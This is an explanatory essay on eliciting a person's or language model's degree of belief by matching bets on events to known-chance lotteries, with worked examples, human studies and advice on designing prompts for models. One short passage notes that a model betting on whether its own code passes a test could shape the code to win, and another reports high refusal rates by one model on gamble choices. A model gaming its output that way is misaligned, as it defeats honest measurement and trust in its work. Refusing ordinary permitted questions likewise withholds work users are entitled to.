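# Measuring a language model's credences by matching bets to lotteries

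## Credences, bets and matching probabilities

A matching probability measures how strongly someone believes something without asking them for a number. The person chooses between two options with the same prize. One pays if some uncertain event happens, and the other is a lottery that pays with a known chance. Nearly everyone would rather bet on the event when the lottery's chance is tiny, and would rather have the lottery when its chance is close to certain. The matching probability is the chance in between at which the person doesn't care which option they get. Decision theorists and economists developed the method for people, but a researcher can also give a language model the same choice in a prompt.

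The method aims to measure a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). For example, a weather forecaster might choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 with probability p. The first option is an event bet, which pays a fixed prize if a named event happens or a claim is true, and nothing otherwise. The second is a known-chance lottery, which pays the same prize with a stated probability p, like drawing one ball from a drum of 100 and winning if it is marked.

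Suppose p rises from zero in steps of 0.05. The forecaster bets on rain at every step up to 0.30 and takes the lottery from 0.35 onward. Her matching probability therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.35, and the midpoint, 0.325, is off by at most 0.025. Smaller steps narrow the range. If she still bets on rain at 0.32 and takes the lottery at 0.33, the midpoint is again 0.325, but it is now off by at most 0.005.

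We can treat that figure as her credence in rain because both options pay $100 if they succeed and nothing if they fail, so they differ only in how likely they are to pay. If she is indifferent between them, she must think rain exactly as likely as a win in the lottery. The most troublesome of the conditions for this inference is that she has no ambiguity attitude, meaning she neither likes nor dislikes a bet just because nobody has told her the chances.

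The event also has to be definite. "Rain tomorrow" leaves open where, between which hours, and whether a few drops count. Decision analysts test for this by considering whether a clairvoyant who knows the whole future could settle the bet without asking what the question meant.

Experiments with people usually present the choices as a list. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, gives a version with 100 rows. (BDM stands for Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who published a related procedure in 1964 for measuring what an object is worth to someone.) Each row offers a choice between a bet that pays $20 if the event occurs and a lottery that pays $20 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the top row to 100% in the bottom one. The subject names the row at which she would switch from the bet to the lottery. The experimenter then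 picks a row at random and gives her the option she chose there. By her own estimate, misreporting her switching point cannot raise her chance of winning and may lower it. If the forecaster claimed to switch at 50% and the 45% row were drawn, she would get the bet on rain, which she gives a 32.5% chance of paying, instead of the 45% lottery.

### From Ramsey to the probability wheel

The idea that choices reveal degrees of belief goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey wanted a "purely psychological method of measuring belief", and he started with the degree of belief that is easiest to measure, one half. Suppose one bet pays $100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, while another pays $100 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. Someone who is indifferent between the two bets believes in rain to degree one half.

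That test needs no lottery and no knowledge of how much the person values money, beyond the fact that they prefer $100 to nothing. Rain and no rain are here what later writers call exchangeable events: two events that an agent is equally willing to bet on, and so treats as equally likely. (The trick extends to fractions other than one half, with more events.)

For beliefs of other strengths Ramsey used prices, after first measuring how much the person values each outcome. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, restates the procedure in modern notation. Find a better outcome b, a worse outcome w, and a middling outcome m, such that the person is indifferent between having m for certain and a gamble that yields b if the event E happens and w if it doesn't. Write u for utility, the number that represents how much the person values an outcome. If the person maximizes expected utility,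 then

p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar result. In a preface to de Finetti's *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad*, the translator Roberto Torretti credits both men with discovering independently, shortly before 1930, that an agent who avoids bets that lose whatever happens must keep their estimates consistent with the rules of probability. De Finetti measured credences by the betting quotient, which is the price a person regards as fair for a ticket divided by what the ticket pays. Someone who thinks $40 is fair for a $100 ticket on rain, and $70 is fair for a $100 ticket on no rain, has quotients of 0.4 and 0.7. A bookmaker can sell this person both tickets for $110. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer loses $10 whether or not it rains.

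Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) defines belief without money prices. A person holds one event more probable than another if they would rather stake a given prize on it. This orders events by probability, but assigning numbers to them takes many comparisons. In *ExpEcon Methods*, his lecture slides on experimental economics, Healy objects that Savage's framework requires a person's entire preference ordering to identify their beliefs, which means asking too many questions. Anscombe and Aumann (1963) used a framework that also includes lotteries with known chances, so a single indifference can identify a belief. To have belief p in an event is to be indifferent between receiving a prize if the event occurs and receiving the same prize with probability p.

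Practitioners could use this to get probabilities from business executives who were not used to giving them. Howard Raiffa taught the comparison with a reference lottery in his lectures on decision analysis in the 1960s. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975) described how the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute elicited probabilities in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

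The group's favourite tool was the probability wheel, a disk with a blue sector, a red sector and a fixed pointer in the middle. The analyst asks the executive whether he would rather bet that next year's production will stay below some figure or that the pointer will be in the red when the disk stops. The analyst then makes the red sector larger or smaller until the executive finds the two bets equally attractive. The red share of the disk is then the executive's probability that production will stay below that figure.

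An urn of 1,000 balls in two colours would also work, but the group found that people could picture the wheel more easily. People are bad at telling one thin sector from another, so the wheel was useful only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. For rarer events, the analysts suggested reference events such as ten heads in a row, which has a chance of roughly one in a thousand. The chance of such an event is fixed, so the analyst can't adjust it like the size of the red sector. Instead, the analyst has to change the threshold in the question, for example by raising the production figure until the executive finds the two bets equally good.

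As far as Healy knows, the experimental economist David Grether was the first to pay people for choices of this kind to elicit their beliefs, in 1981. Several others came up with the idea independently, and Edi Karni studied it formally in 2009. Other accounts begin with a 1973 paper by the psychologists Ducharme and Donnell. Healy himself thinks the whole scheme "comes straight out of Savage", who had already mentioned paying for one question chosen at random.

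### Why a lottery and not a price

A quicker way to measure the forecaster's credence, due to de Finetti, is to ask her how much guaranteed money she would accept in place of the bet on rain, and divide that amount by 100.

But her answer depends on how much she values money as well as on what she believes. Suppose her utility for x dollars is √x, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and her credence in rain is 0.5. The $100 bet then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. A sure sum s has the same utility when √s = 5, so s = $25. Dividing this price by the $100 prize gives 0.25, half her actual credence.

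Inferring her credence from the odds she accepts fails in the same way. Suppose she has only $100 and can stake all of it on rain. Keeping the money gives her a utility of √100 = 10. Betting it to win an amount y gives her an expected utility of 0.5 × √(100 + y), which reaches 10 only when y = $300. She therefore needs odds of three to one, and a bookmaker who reads those odds as a probability gets 100/400, or 0.25 again.

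Now put the bet against a lottery. The bet on rain is still worth 0.5 × √100, and the lottery is worth p × √100. The two are equal when p = 0.5. The square root appears on both sides and cancels, as would any other utility for money, so long as she prefers $100 to nothing. Under √x the betting quotient comes out as the square of the credence, and so the distortion is worst, in proportion, for unlikely events:

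| Credence in rain | Sure sum equal to the $100 bet | Price divided by prize | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.325 | $10.56 | 0.106 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | $25.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | $81.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Ramsey's formula gives the right answer in this example. With m = $25, b = $100 and w = $0, the credence is (5 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.5. But the formula takes the utilities as given, so someone has to measure them first, and errors in that measurement lead to errors in the credence.

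Some caution also can't be captured by a utility function for money. Neth describes two people, Alice and Bob, who both value money linearly and know that a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads, but Bob will pay only 10 cents because he gives bad outcomes extra weight whenever he faces risk. Applied to Bob's price, Ramsey's method gives him a credence of 0.1 in heads, which is wrong because he knows the coin is fair. Neth uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which Bob applies a risk function r to every probability, with r(0.5) = 0.1. Matching the bet to a lottery avoids this problem too. Bob would apply the same function to the lottery's chance p, and since r always rises with probability, r(p) equals r(0.5) only when p is 0.5.

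Risk aversion makes it harder to infer someone's credence from their choice when one option is a sure sum, even if the question is coarse. Healy considers a menu of three options: $100 if the event happens, $100 if it doesn't, or $75 regardless. Someone who values money linearly takes the $75 when their credence is between 0.25 and 0.75. With a utility of √x, the $75 is worth about 8.66 and a certain $100 is worth 10, so the person takes the $75 at any credence from about 0.13 to 0.87. An observer who sees someone take the $75 can't tell how much of the choice reflects their credence and how much reflects risk aversion. Savage proposed two remedies in 1971. One was to keep the stakes small, and the other was to reward people with chances of winning a prize, so that they never compare a bet with a sure sum. The known-chance lottery follows the same principle as the second remedy.

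### Three readings of a language model's uncertainty

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software divides the scores by a setting called temperature and turns the results into probabilities. It then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, "A" and "B", and A's score is higher by 1. The probability of drawing A is 88% at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1, and 62% at temperature 2. It approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

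So there are at least three things a researcher could mean by the model's uncertainty about rain, and they can disagree.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it is asked "Will it rain tomorrow?", the probability of "Yes" as the next token is a probability about words, which can differ from the model's credence that it will rain. A model that treats rain as 30% likely might put 95% on "No", because "No" is the better one-word answer. It might also split its probability between "No", "Probably" and "It", three openings that could lead to the same forecast.

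A stated probability is the number or phrase, such as "30%" or "fairly unlikely", that a model gives when asked directly how likely something is. Stated probabilities are easy to collect and read. However, the model may have learned to write the figures people tend to use in forecasts without those figures guiding anything else it does.

The third way to read a model's credence is from its choices. The prompt offers a bet on the event and a lottery that wins with probability p, the model picks one, and the researcher varies p. A choice is also output as a token, so this method does not observe the model's internals. Its advantage is that the model never has to produce a probability and only has to respond sensibly to the one it is given.

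Whether choices are freer of artifacts than stated probabilities needs to be tested. A choice can't come out as a suspiciously round number, but it can have other faults, most obviously order bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label, regardless of what it offers. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, in the paper Howard and Matheson reprinted, assume that the subject has stable underlying knowledge, and they call any gap between that knowledge and the subject's answers a bias. A language model may not have such stable knowledge, which is a deeper problem than order bias. If two wordings of the same bet give different matching probabilities, one of them may be biased, or the model may have no single credence to measure.

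A model's choices can also be noisy. The forecaster switched only once, but a model may take the lottery in seven runs out of ten at p = 0.40 and in four out of ten at p = 0.30. A response curve plots the share of choices that go to the lottery against p. It is a step for the forecaster and a slope for a noisy chooser. The natural estimate of a noisy model's matching probability is the indifference point, the p at which the model picks each option half of the time. The noise scale is the width of the range of p over which the curve climbs from mostly event bet to mostly lottery.

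Noise matters because bisection, the quickest way to find a switch point, assumes there is none. Bisection halves the interval of possible values after each choice. The forecaster's first choice is at p = 0.50, where she takes the lottery, so her matching probability must be lower. At 0.25 she bets on rain, at 0.375 she takes the lottery, at 0.3125 she bets on rain, and at 0.34375 she takes the lottery. These five choices narrow her matching probability to between 0.3125 and 0.34375.

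If a model with the same indifference point goes through the same five-question search but wrongly chooses the bet on rain in the first question, the search permanently rules out everything below 0.50. Even if the model correctly takes the lottery at every later step, the search ends between 0.50 and 0.53125. This interval is as narrow as the forecaster's, and nothing about it shows that the answer is wrong. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the model may still change its choice when the order of the options is swapped.

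## What must hold for an indifference point to be a credence

The forecaster's utility for money cancelled out of her choice between rain and the lottery, and the same happens with any utility function. Let x be the prize, y what she gets if she loses, and P(E) her credence in the event E. If she maximizes expected utility, the two options are worth

event bet: P(E)·u(x) + (1 − P(E))·u(y)

lottery: p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)

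Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(P(E) − p) × (u(x) − u(y)).

If she prefers x to y, then u(x) − u(y) is positive, so the product has the same sign as P(E) − p. She bets on the event when P(E) is greater than p, takes the lottery when P(E) is less than p, and is indifferent only when the two are equal. The curvature of u makes no difference, because each option pays either x or y.

The size of the prize affects how much she loses by choosing wrongly, but it should not change her indifference point for an event. Healy calls this requirement "stakes independence", and researchers can check it by varying the prize. If someone matches rain at 0.33 when the prize is $100 and at 0.45 when it is $10, at least one of those figures is not her credence.

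The result holds under two assumptions weaker than expected utility, as Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) point out in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*. The first is probabilistic sophistication, which Mark Machina and David Schmeidler formulated in 1992. It means roughly that a person attaches probabilities to events and then ranks bets on them as she would rank lotteries with those chances. The second is dominance, which means that between two lotteries with the same two payoffs, she prefers the one with the higher chance of the larger payoff.

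Probabilistic sophistication implies that the forecaster is indifferent between the bet on rain and a lottery that wins with probability P(E). Dominance implies that she prefers that lottery to one that wins with probability p if and only if P(E) is greater than p. The proof doesn't assume anything about how much better a 60% chance is than a 30% chance, so Bob, who gives bad outcomes extra weight, still has a matching probability equal to his credence. The proof doesn't apply to someone who dislikes unknown chances, because she violates probabilistic sophistication.

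### Asking for the threshold directly

An agent who names the row where she switches in a list of choices is reporting a threshold. In the mechanism that Grether proposed and Karni analysed, she reports the threshold as a number r, without a list. The experimenter draws p at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If p is greater than r, the agent gets a lottery with chance p of winning. Otherwise she gets the event bet.

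Write q for her credence. She receives the event bet with probability r, and it wins with probability q. She receives a lottery with probability 1 − r, and its chance of winning averages (1 + r)/2, halfway between r and 1. Her total chance of winning is therefore

W(r) = rq + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2 = rq + (1 − r²)/2.

An honest report, r = q, gives W(q) = (1 + q²)/2. The cost of any other report is

W(q) − W(r) = (q² − 2rq + r²)/2 = (r − q)²/2.

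The formula also follows without the algebra. A misreport matters only if p lands between r and q, which happens with probability |r − q|. The agent then gets the worse option, which is worse by |r − q|/2 on average. The expected loss is the product of these two quantities, (r − q)²/2.

This penalty is very small. An error of 0.1 lowers the forecaster's chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth ten cents if the prize is $20. If she reports 0.50 when her credence is 0.325, she loses about 1.5 percentage points. Healy shows that the mechanism is equivalent to half of a quadratic scoring rule, which penalizes a forecast by its squared error, plus a term that the report can't affect. Under the full quadratic rule, an error of 0.1 would lower her chance of winning by one percentage point. Honest reporting is best under either rule, but an agent with even a slight reason to shade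 her report loses very little by doing so.

When the forecaster makes each choice separately, a mistake near the indifference point also lowers her chance of winning only slightly. Taking the lottery at p = 0.30 lowers it by 0.025, while betting on rain at p = 0.90 lowers it by 0.575. If she makes mistakes less often when they lower her chance more, they will cluster around the value the experimenter wants to find.

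### How people handle the two versions

In *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, Hao and Houser (2011) tested both versions on 130 people from an undergraduate subject pool at George Mason University. They gave each subject a credence, so that errors would reflect the method and not bad forecasting. Bag A held ten chips, of which two were white for half of the subjects and three for the other half. Bag B also held ten chips, and the number of white ones was equally likely to be anything from one to nine. A white chip paid $10 and a black one $1.

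In the stated-threshold version, the subject typed the smallest number of white chips at which she would draw from bag B instead of bag A. In the repeated-choice version, a screen counted up from 1, one number every five seconds, and she pressed a key when she wanted to switch to bag B. If the count reached the number of white chips in bag B before she pressed the key, it stopped and she drew from bag A. So each time a new number appeared, she learned that bag B had at least that many white chips, and she had another chance to switch.

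For someone with two white chips in bag A, switching at either two or three is optimal, because at two the bags are equally good. In the first round, 47% of the subjects who stated a threshold gave an optimal one. Under repeated choice, 64% of those who switched before the count stopped did so at an optimal point, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.096). In a surprise second round the figures were 57% and 60%, and Hao and Houser found no detectable difference in accuracy between the two versions.

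Part of the first-round gap comes from missing data. The count stopped before 30 of the 77 subjects had switched, which removes high thresholds more often than low ones. Since the right answers were low, this favoured repeated choice. To check for this, Hao and Houser discarded stated thresholds at random in the same way 10,000 times. The remaining answers still differed from the repeated-choice group's (p = 0.014). The most common was one chip, while the repeated-choice group most often switched at three. So repeated choice probably helped novices somewhat. But it is more striking that about half of the novices who had to state a threshold got it wrong when they could see the chips. Random guesses would have been right 22% of the time.

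Other experiments suggest that presentation matters. Healy reports that Holt and Smith (2016) got more accurate answers when they showed the mechanism as a list of choices than when they described it as a threshold and a random draw. He also describes an experiment he ran with Alexander Brown, in which subjects misreported when all the rows were on one screen but answered truthfully when each row had its own screen and the rows came in random order. Healy considers showing rows separately impractical for most experiments with people, but it is much easier with a language model, which can answer each row in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others.

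Explaining the incentives may not help either. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a related method, the binarized scoring rule, which uses the quadratic score to set a subject's chance of winning a prize. Subjects who had information about the incentives misreported more and shifted their answers towards the centre. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such mechanisms with asking people without payment, and found that the mechanisms' theoretical advantages don't always lead to better data, according to a summary in 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

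A more basic reason to prefer separate choices with a language model is that a stated threshold is a number the model writes, so it can have the same faults as a stated probability.

### The prize must be worth the same either way

The proof at the start used the same utility function, u, whether or not E happened. That is wrong for someone who has something else at stake in the event. For example, a farmer might think a drought is 20% likely. In a drought she would be short of money, and an extra $100 would be worth twice as much to her as in a normal year.

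Her choice between the bet and the lottery only makes a difference in two situations. Either there is a drought and the lottery would have lost, or there is no drought and the lottery would have won. Let D₁ be the value to her of winning the prize if E happens, and D₀ its value if E doesn't. She is indifferent when

q(1 − p)·D₁ = (1 − q)p·D₀, or p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × D₁/D₀.

Her credence in a drought is 0.20, so her odds are 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 1 to 2, which makes her matching probability 1/3. In the extreme case of a bet that pays $100 if the dollar becomes worthless, D₁ is zero, so the matching probability is also zero, even for someone who is nearly sure that the dollar will collapse.

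More choices of the same kind won't fix this, because the farmer's choices depend only on the product of her odds and the ratio D₁/D₀. She behaves exactly like someone who has nothing at stake and a credence of 1/3. Economists therefore usually assume that the rest of the agent's wealth does not depend on the event, which is called the "no-stakes condition". Hao and Houser knew of no evidence on how much violations of it matter in practice.

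A language model has no harvest to lose, but it could still treat a win differently depending on the event. If a model avoided options that pay out when an earthquake kills people, D₁ would be smaller than D₀ for that event, and the model would appear to have a low credence in earthquakes.

### The agent must not be able to change the event

If someone offers you $100 on condition that you send an email today, your matching probability will be close to 1, because you will send the email. This is a good measure of what you believe once you have been offered the bet, but we can't infer much from it about how likely you were to send the email before the offer.

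*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) gives a less obvious case. A subject answers some questions and then reports her belief that her score exceeds a threshold. The mechanism described above determines her payment for the report. In the example, she can guarantee a score of 1, which is over the threshold, by giving a different answer to each question. She can then report a belief of 1 and collect the largest possible payment. If she isn't confident enough of the right answer, this earns her more overall than answering as well as she can. The belief she reports is true, but the offer to pay for it gave her a reason not to answer as well as she could.

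The same could happen with a language model that bets on whether its code will pass a test and then writes the code. An easy precaution is to offer the bet only after the model has committed to its output. The output is then fixed, and the model can only be uncertain about whether it is right.

### The agent must have no taste for betting on itself

Even when the answer is fixed first, an agent may like to bet on its own answers. Psychologists have long argued that people prefer a bet on their own ability to a lottery with the same chance of winning, which they call a preference for control. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, measured how much this preference distorts matching probabilities.

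The participants were 610 students recruited in Amsterdam and Munich. Each student first did a visual task with ten rounds. In each round, a string of numbers appeared briefly on the screen and she tried to reproduce it. She then learned what fraction she had got right. Next, she tried three sample questions from a logic quiz and, before taking the quiz itself, reported the chance that she would place in the top half of quiz-takers.

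One group reported through the standard mechanism, in which a random draw determined whether a student bet on her placement in the quiz or on a random device. In the other group, a bet on the student's own performance in a visual task replaced the random device, so both possible bets were on herself. She won the visual-task bet only if she had succeeded in a randomly chosen round.

The experimenters adjusted the payoffs so that the alternative to the quiz bet was equally good in both groups. A winning ticket in the standard group had a 30% chance of paying €20. A student in the other group who had got 60% of the visual rounds right received a ticket that had a 50% chance of paying if the chosen round was a success, so the overall chance was also 30% (0.6 × 0.5). This adjustment can't work for anyone who got fewer than 30% right, so Benoît and colleagues dropped 74 students and analysed the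 other 536.

The average reported chance of placing in the top half was 64.21% in the standard group and 54.54% in the group whose members always bet on themselves. Someone who cared only about money would give the same report in either group. Only half of quiz-takers can place in the top half, so a well-calibrated group should average 50%. The standard group's average therefore shows 14.21 points of apparent overconfidence. At least 9.67 points of this, or 68%, come from motives other than money rather than from what the students believed.

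To isolate the taste for control, Benoît and colleagues assume that a win through one's own performance is worth a fraction C more than the same win by luck. The bet on oneself is then worth q(1 + C) and the lottery is worth p, so the indifference point is q(1 + C) instead of q. Dividing the gap of 9.67 by 54.54 gives C = 0.177, so students inflate their reports by about 18%. This figure relies on students caring equally about success in both tasks. If success in the visual task felt less like their own achievement than success in the quiz, their true taste for betting on the quiz would be larger.

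In a second experiment, with 196 students, some reported their chance of placing in the top half and bet on doing well, while others reported their chance of placing in the bottom half and bet on doing badly. If people liked any bet on their own performance, both groups should have inflated their reports. But the first group put its chance of placing in the top half at 66.2% on average, and the second group's reports implied 67.9%, which was not significantly different. On its own, this result is consistent with people having no taste for control. Given the first experiment, Benoît and colleagues conclude that people like being paid for doing well as much as they dislike being paid for doing badly.

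If they are right, a natural check on matching probabilities, whether those for an event and its opposite add up to 1, would not reveal the problem. Here 66.2% and 32.1% add up to 98.3%, which is nearly 1, but only because the liking raises one figure by as much as the dislike lowers the other.

This matters for language models because researchers often want to know how confident a model is in its own answers. Suppose a model has answered that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the prompt offers a choice between $100 if "your answer is correct" and a lottery. If the model's taste were as strong as the students', a credence of 0.60 would give a matching probability of 0.71. The human result isn't evidence that models have such a taste, but a researcher can test for it. The simplest test is to offer the same bet on "the capital of Australia is Canberra", without mentioning who gave the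 answer, and see whether the indifference point moves.

The researcher could also use the design of the visual task. To replace the 70% lottery, they could take 100 earlier answers by the same model, 70 of them correct, and offer the model a prize if an answer drawn at random from the 100 is correct. The model would then win either option only if one of its own answers is correct.

Even bets on outside events may be affected by a preference for one way of being paid over another. Benoît and colleagues argue that someone who puts an 80% chance on rain has in effect predicted rain, and may prefer being paid for a correct prediction to being paid by a random device.

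### What a prize means when nobody pays it

A language model that wins one of these bets receives nothing. This is Herrmann and Levinstein's main objection, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), to measuring a model's beliefs with bets or scoring rules. They write that a model can't receive payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it had a bank account. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly describes deployed models as receiving no direct reward or punishment for answering honestly or dishonestly.

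The argument from incentives fails here because the prize doesn't exist. A misreport of 0.1 lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point, but with nothing to win, the mechanism of Grether and Karni gives a model no reason to be honest. If the model takes the lottery at p = 0.40, the researcher can conclude only that it treated the lottery as the better way to follow the instruction to prefer winning. A model that ignores the instruction, perhaps because it treats known chances as more prudent, will still have an indifference point, but that point won't be its credence.

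Hypothetical bets avoid one restriction that applies to paid bets. Healy warns that experimenters must be able to observe the event, and prove to the subject whether it happened, before the experiment ends. He suspects that no strictly incentive-compatible method exists for events that nobody can verify. A researcher can offer a model a hypothetical bet on something that won't be settled for fifty years, because there is no payout to arrange. But without a payout, the bet also lacks the incentives that the restriction is meant to protect.

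Still, someone can use their beliefs in a choice without gaining anything from it. A broker on a fixed salary, for example, gains nothing when a client's bet on rain wins. But if she follows the client's instruction to maximize the chance of winning, she has to rely on her own view of the weather, and her choices reveal it. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about training. A system whose goal is to predict text may track the truth as a means to that goal, just as humans evolved to track the truth in some domains even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

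Interpretationists go further and hold that a system believes something exactly when an observer can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational agent with that belief and certain desires. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) adopts this view from Goldstein and Lederman. On this view, it doesn't matter whether anyone pays out the bets. Suppose a model bets on rain when the lottery's chance of winning is below 0.33 and takes the lottery when it is above. If the model also raises that threshold when it reads a worse forecast, and acts on the same figure in other decisions, then on this view it believes in rain to degree 0.33. Smolin and Wilder find that they can largely predict capable models' bets and other decisions from a single inferred belief.

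Some will require more than this for a belief. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) distinguishes credences that cause behaviour from credences that are only formal constructs derived from choices, and argues that the second kind could not explain a model's behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise require that a model use a representation of the truth to select its output, and they would look for that representation in the model's internal activations.

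The interpretationist is right that a model's choices can be informative even if it is never paid. If a model adjusts its bets correctly to new evidence about rain, across many prizes and wordings, its choices must depend on some information about rain from that evidence. But a single indifference point is much weaker evidence, because a threshold of 0.33 could be a learned habit, just as a stated probability of 33% could be.

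## Putting the choice to a language model

To measure a model's credence in rain, a researcher could send it the following prompt many times, changing only the lottery's chance:

> You can have one of two options. Each pays $100 on 16 March 2027 if it wins, and nothing if it loses.
>
> Option M wins if at least 1.0 mm of rain falls at the De Bilt weather station in the Netherlands on 14 March 2027, midnight to midnight UTC, according to the daily figures of the Dutch weather service, KNMI.
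>
> Option T has a 35% chance of winning, decided by a random draw on 14 March 2027.
>
> Your only aim is to win the $100. You must choose one option, even if they seem equally good. Reply with only the letter, M or T.

Option M names a place, a day, an amount and a source, so anyone with KNMI's figures could settle the bet. These details affect the answer, since a model might reasonably give "some rain" 60% and "at least 1.0 mm" only 35%. Option M also loses if it rains but KNMI publishes no figure. This hardly matters for a weather station, but it would matter for a bet on whether a government has secretly broken a treaty. A model might give a high probability to the breach and a low one to proof of it, and its matching probability would then be the low one.

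Both options pay the same prize on the same date, and losing has the same result in either. If the lottery paid immediately and the rain bet paid in March, a preference for early money would lower the indifference point.

The sentence about the aim replaces the payment a human subject would get. Asking "Which option do you prefer?" would let the model choose by some other goal, such as sounding prudent. Asking "Which option is more likely to win?" is too specific, because it turns the bet into a direct comparison of two probabilities.

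M and T are better labels than A and B, which have a natural order and double as school grades. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, a 2025 paper on chances expressed in words, uses K and U. "Yes" and "No" are even worse. On yes-or-no questions, *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" in every model it tested, so "Would you accept this bet?" would probably make credences look too low. The word "bet" can have a similar effect. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent rule. Here the model has to take one gamble or the other, so a general reluctance to gamble can't favour either.

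The prompt doesn't offer "no preference" as an answer, because a model could give it over a wide range of p and leave the researcher without a point estimate. A model with no preference then has to pick a letter by some other rule, or it may refuse to choose. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested models on choices between a gamble and a sure amount, and reported very high refusal rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers should count refusals at each p instead of silently dropping them. If refusals mostly replace event bets, dropping them overstates the model's preference for the lottery.

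A program can easily read a one-letter reply, but weaker models don't always answer in the requested format. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could read a model's answers to all 16 of their prompts about it. Among the cases drawn from Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, this rule excluded 37% for Llama 3.1 70B and none for GPT-5.6 Terra.

One-letter replies also let researchers measure the share of choices without sampling hundreds of replies. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) gave an open model choices between gambles A and B, read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, and rescaled them to sum to one. But many newer commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do so only with reasoning switched off, according to *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), by Charles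 Lovering of the AI company Kensho.

### Wordings that can change the result

The prompt can state the lottery's chance of winning as "35%", "7 in 20" or "35 winning balls in an urn of 100". A percentage is short and exact, and can be set to any value the search needs. However, it looks like a stated probability, so it may encourage the model to produce its own and compare the two. An urn makes the lottery a concrete event, like rain, but the colours of the balls can matter. In Lovering's tests with marbles, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all its probability on purple whenever purple came before white, regardless of how many marbles there were of each colour. When white came first, it favoured the more numerous colour 99 times out of 100. Tickets numbered 1 to 100, of which 1 to 35 win, avoid this problem.

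Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether such rewordings affect current models' choices. They had each model choose between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 points in an invented currency, and estimated the sure amount at which it was indifferent. They then tried 37 rewordings, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%". With the most deviant 20% of results excluded, the indifference amount did not change for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or xAI's Grok 4.6, but it varied by up to 0.86 points for Claude Opus 5. A single wording may therefore be enough for some models, but identifying them requires testing several wordings.

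A researcher also has to decide whether the bet is on a fact or on an answer the model has already given. A preference for betting on oneself may affect the choice when the bet is on "your answer is correct", and a bet on the plain claim avoids this. The order of the options also needs extra care when one of them is the model's own answer. In an audit of how models respond to pressure, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that answers were 8.7 percentage points more consistent when the model's own verdict was listed first.

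The prompt above has the model choose for itself, but it could instead have the model advise a user, as in Smolin and Wilder's prompts, which ask whether the model would recommend a bet. Advice makes sense even if a model can't own money, but the model may guess how cautious the user is. In the experiment with points, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, valued the gamble at 9.60 sure points when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a human. Claude Opus 5's values were 9.10 and 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no meaningful change. Extra dislike of risk cancels out when matching a bet to a lottery, but extra dislike of unknown chances doesn't, so both versions are worth running.

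Finally, the researcher can ask each question in a fresh context or ask them all in one conversation. In one conversation, the model sees its earlier choices and may try to be consistent with them, or to alternate. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses this effect by writing the first answer into the conversation before asking the second question. The effect is a problem for a response curve, because the researcher wants to know how the model chooses at p = 0.40 without the influence of having chosen the rain bet at 0.35. Mikaelson and colleagues found that presenting all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved Claude Opus 5's indifference amount by 1.46 points, more than any other format change they tried on it, but made no difference to the other three models in that comparison.

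The same separation is useful when the researcher wants to compare a stated probability with the choices. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for the probability in a separate context that includes the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs, and averages five answers.

### Reasoning before the answer

The most important decision is probably whether to have the model reason before it chooses. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment on two-option choices, has suitable wording for both conditions. Without reasoning, the model must reply with only the letter of its choice. With reasoning, it must think step by step and end with "Therefore, I choose X."

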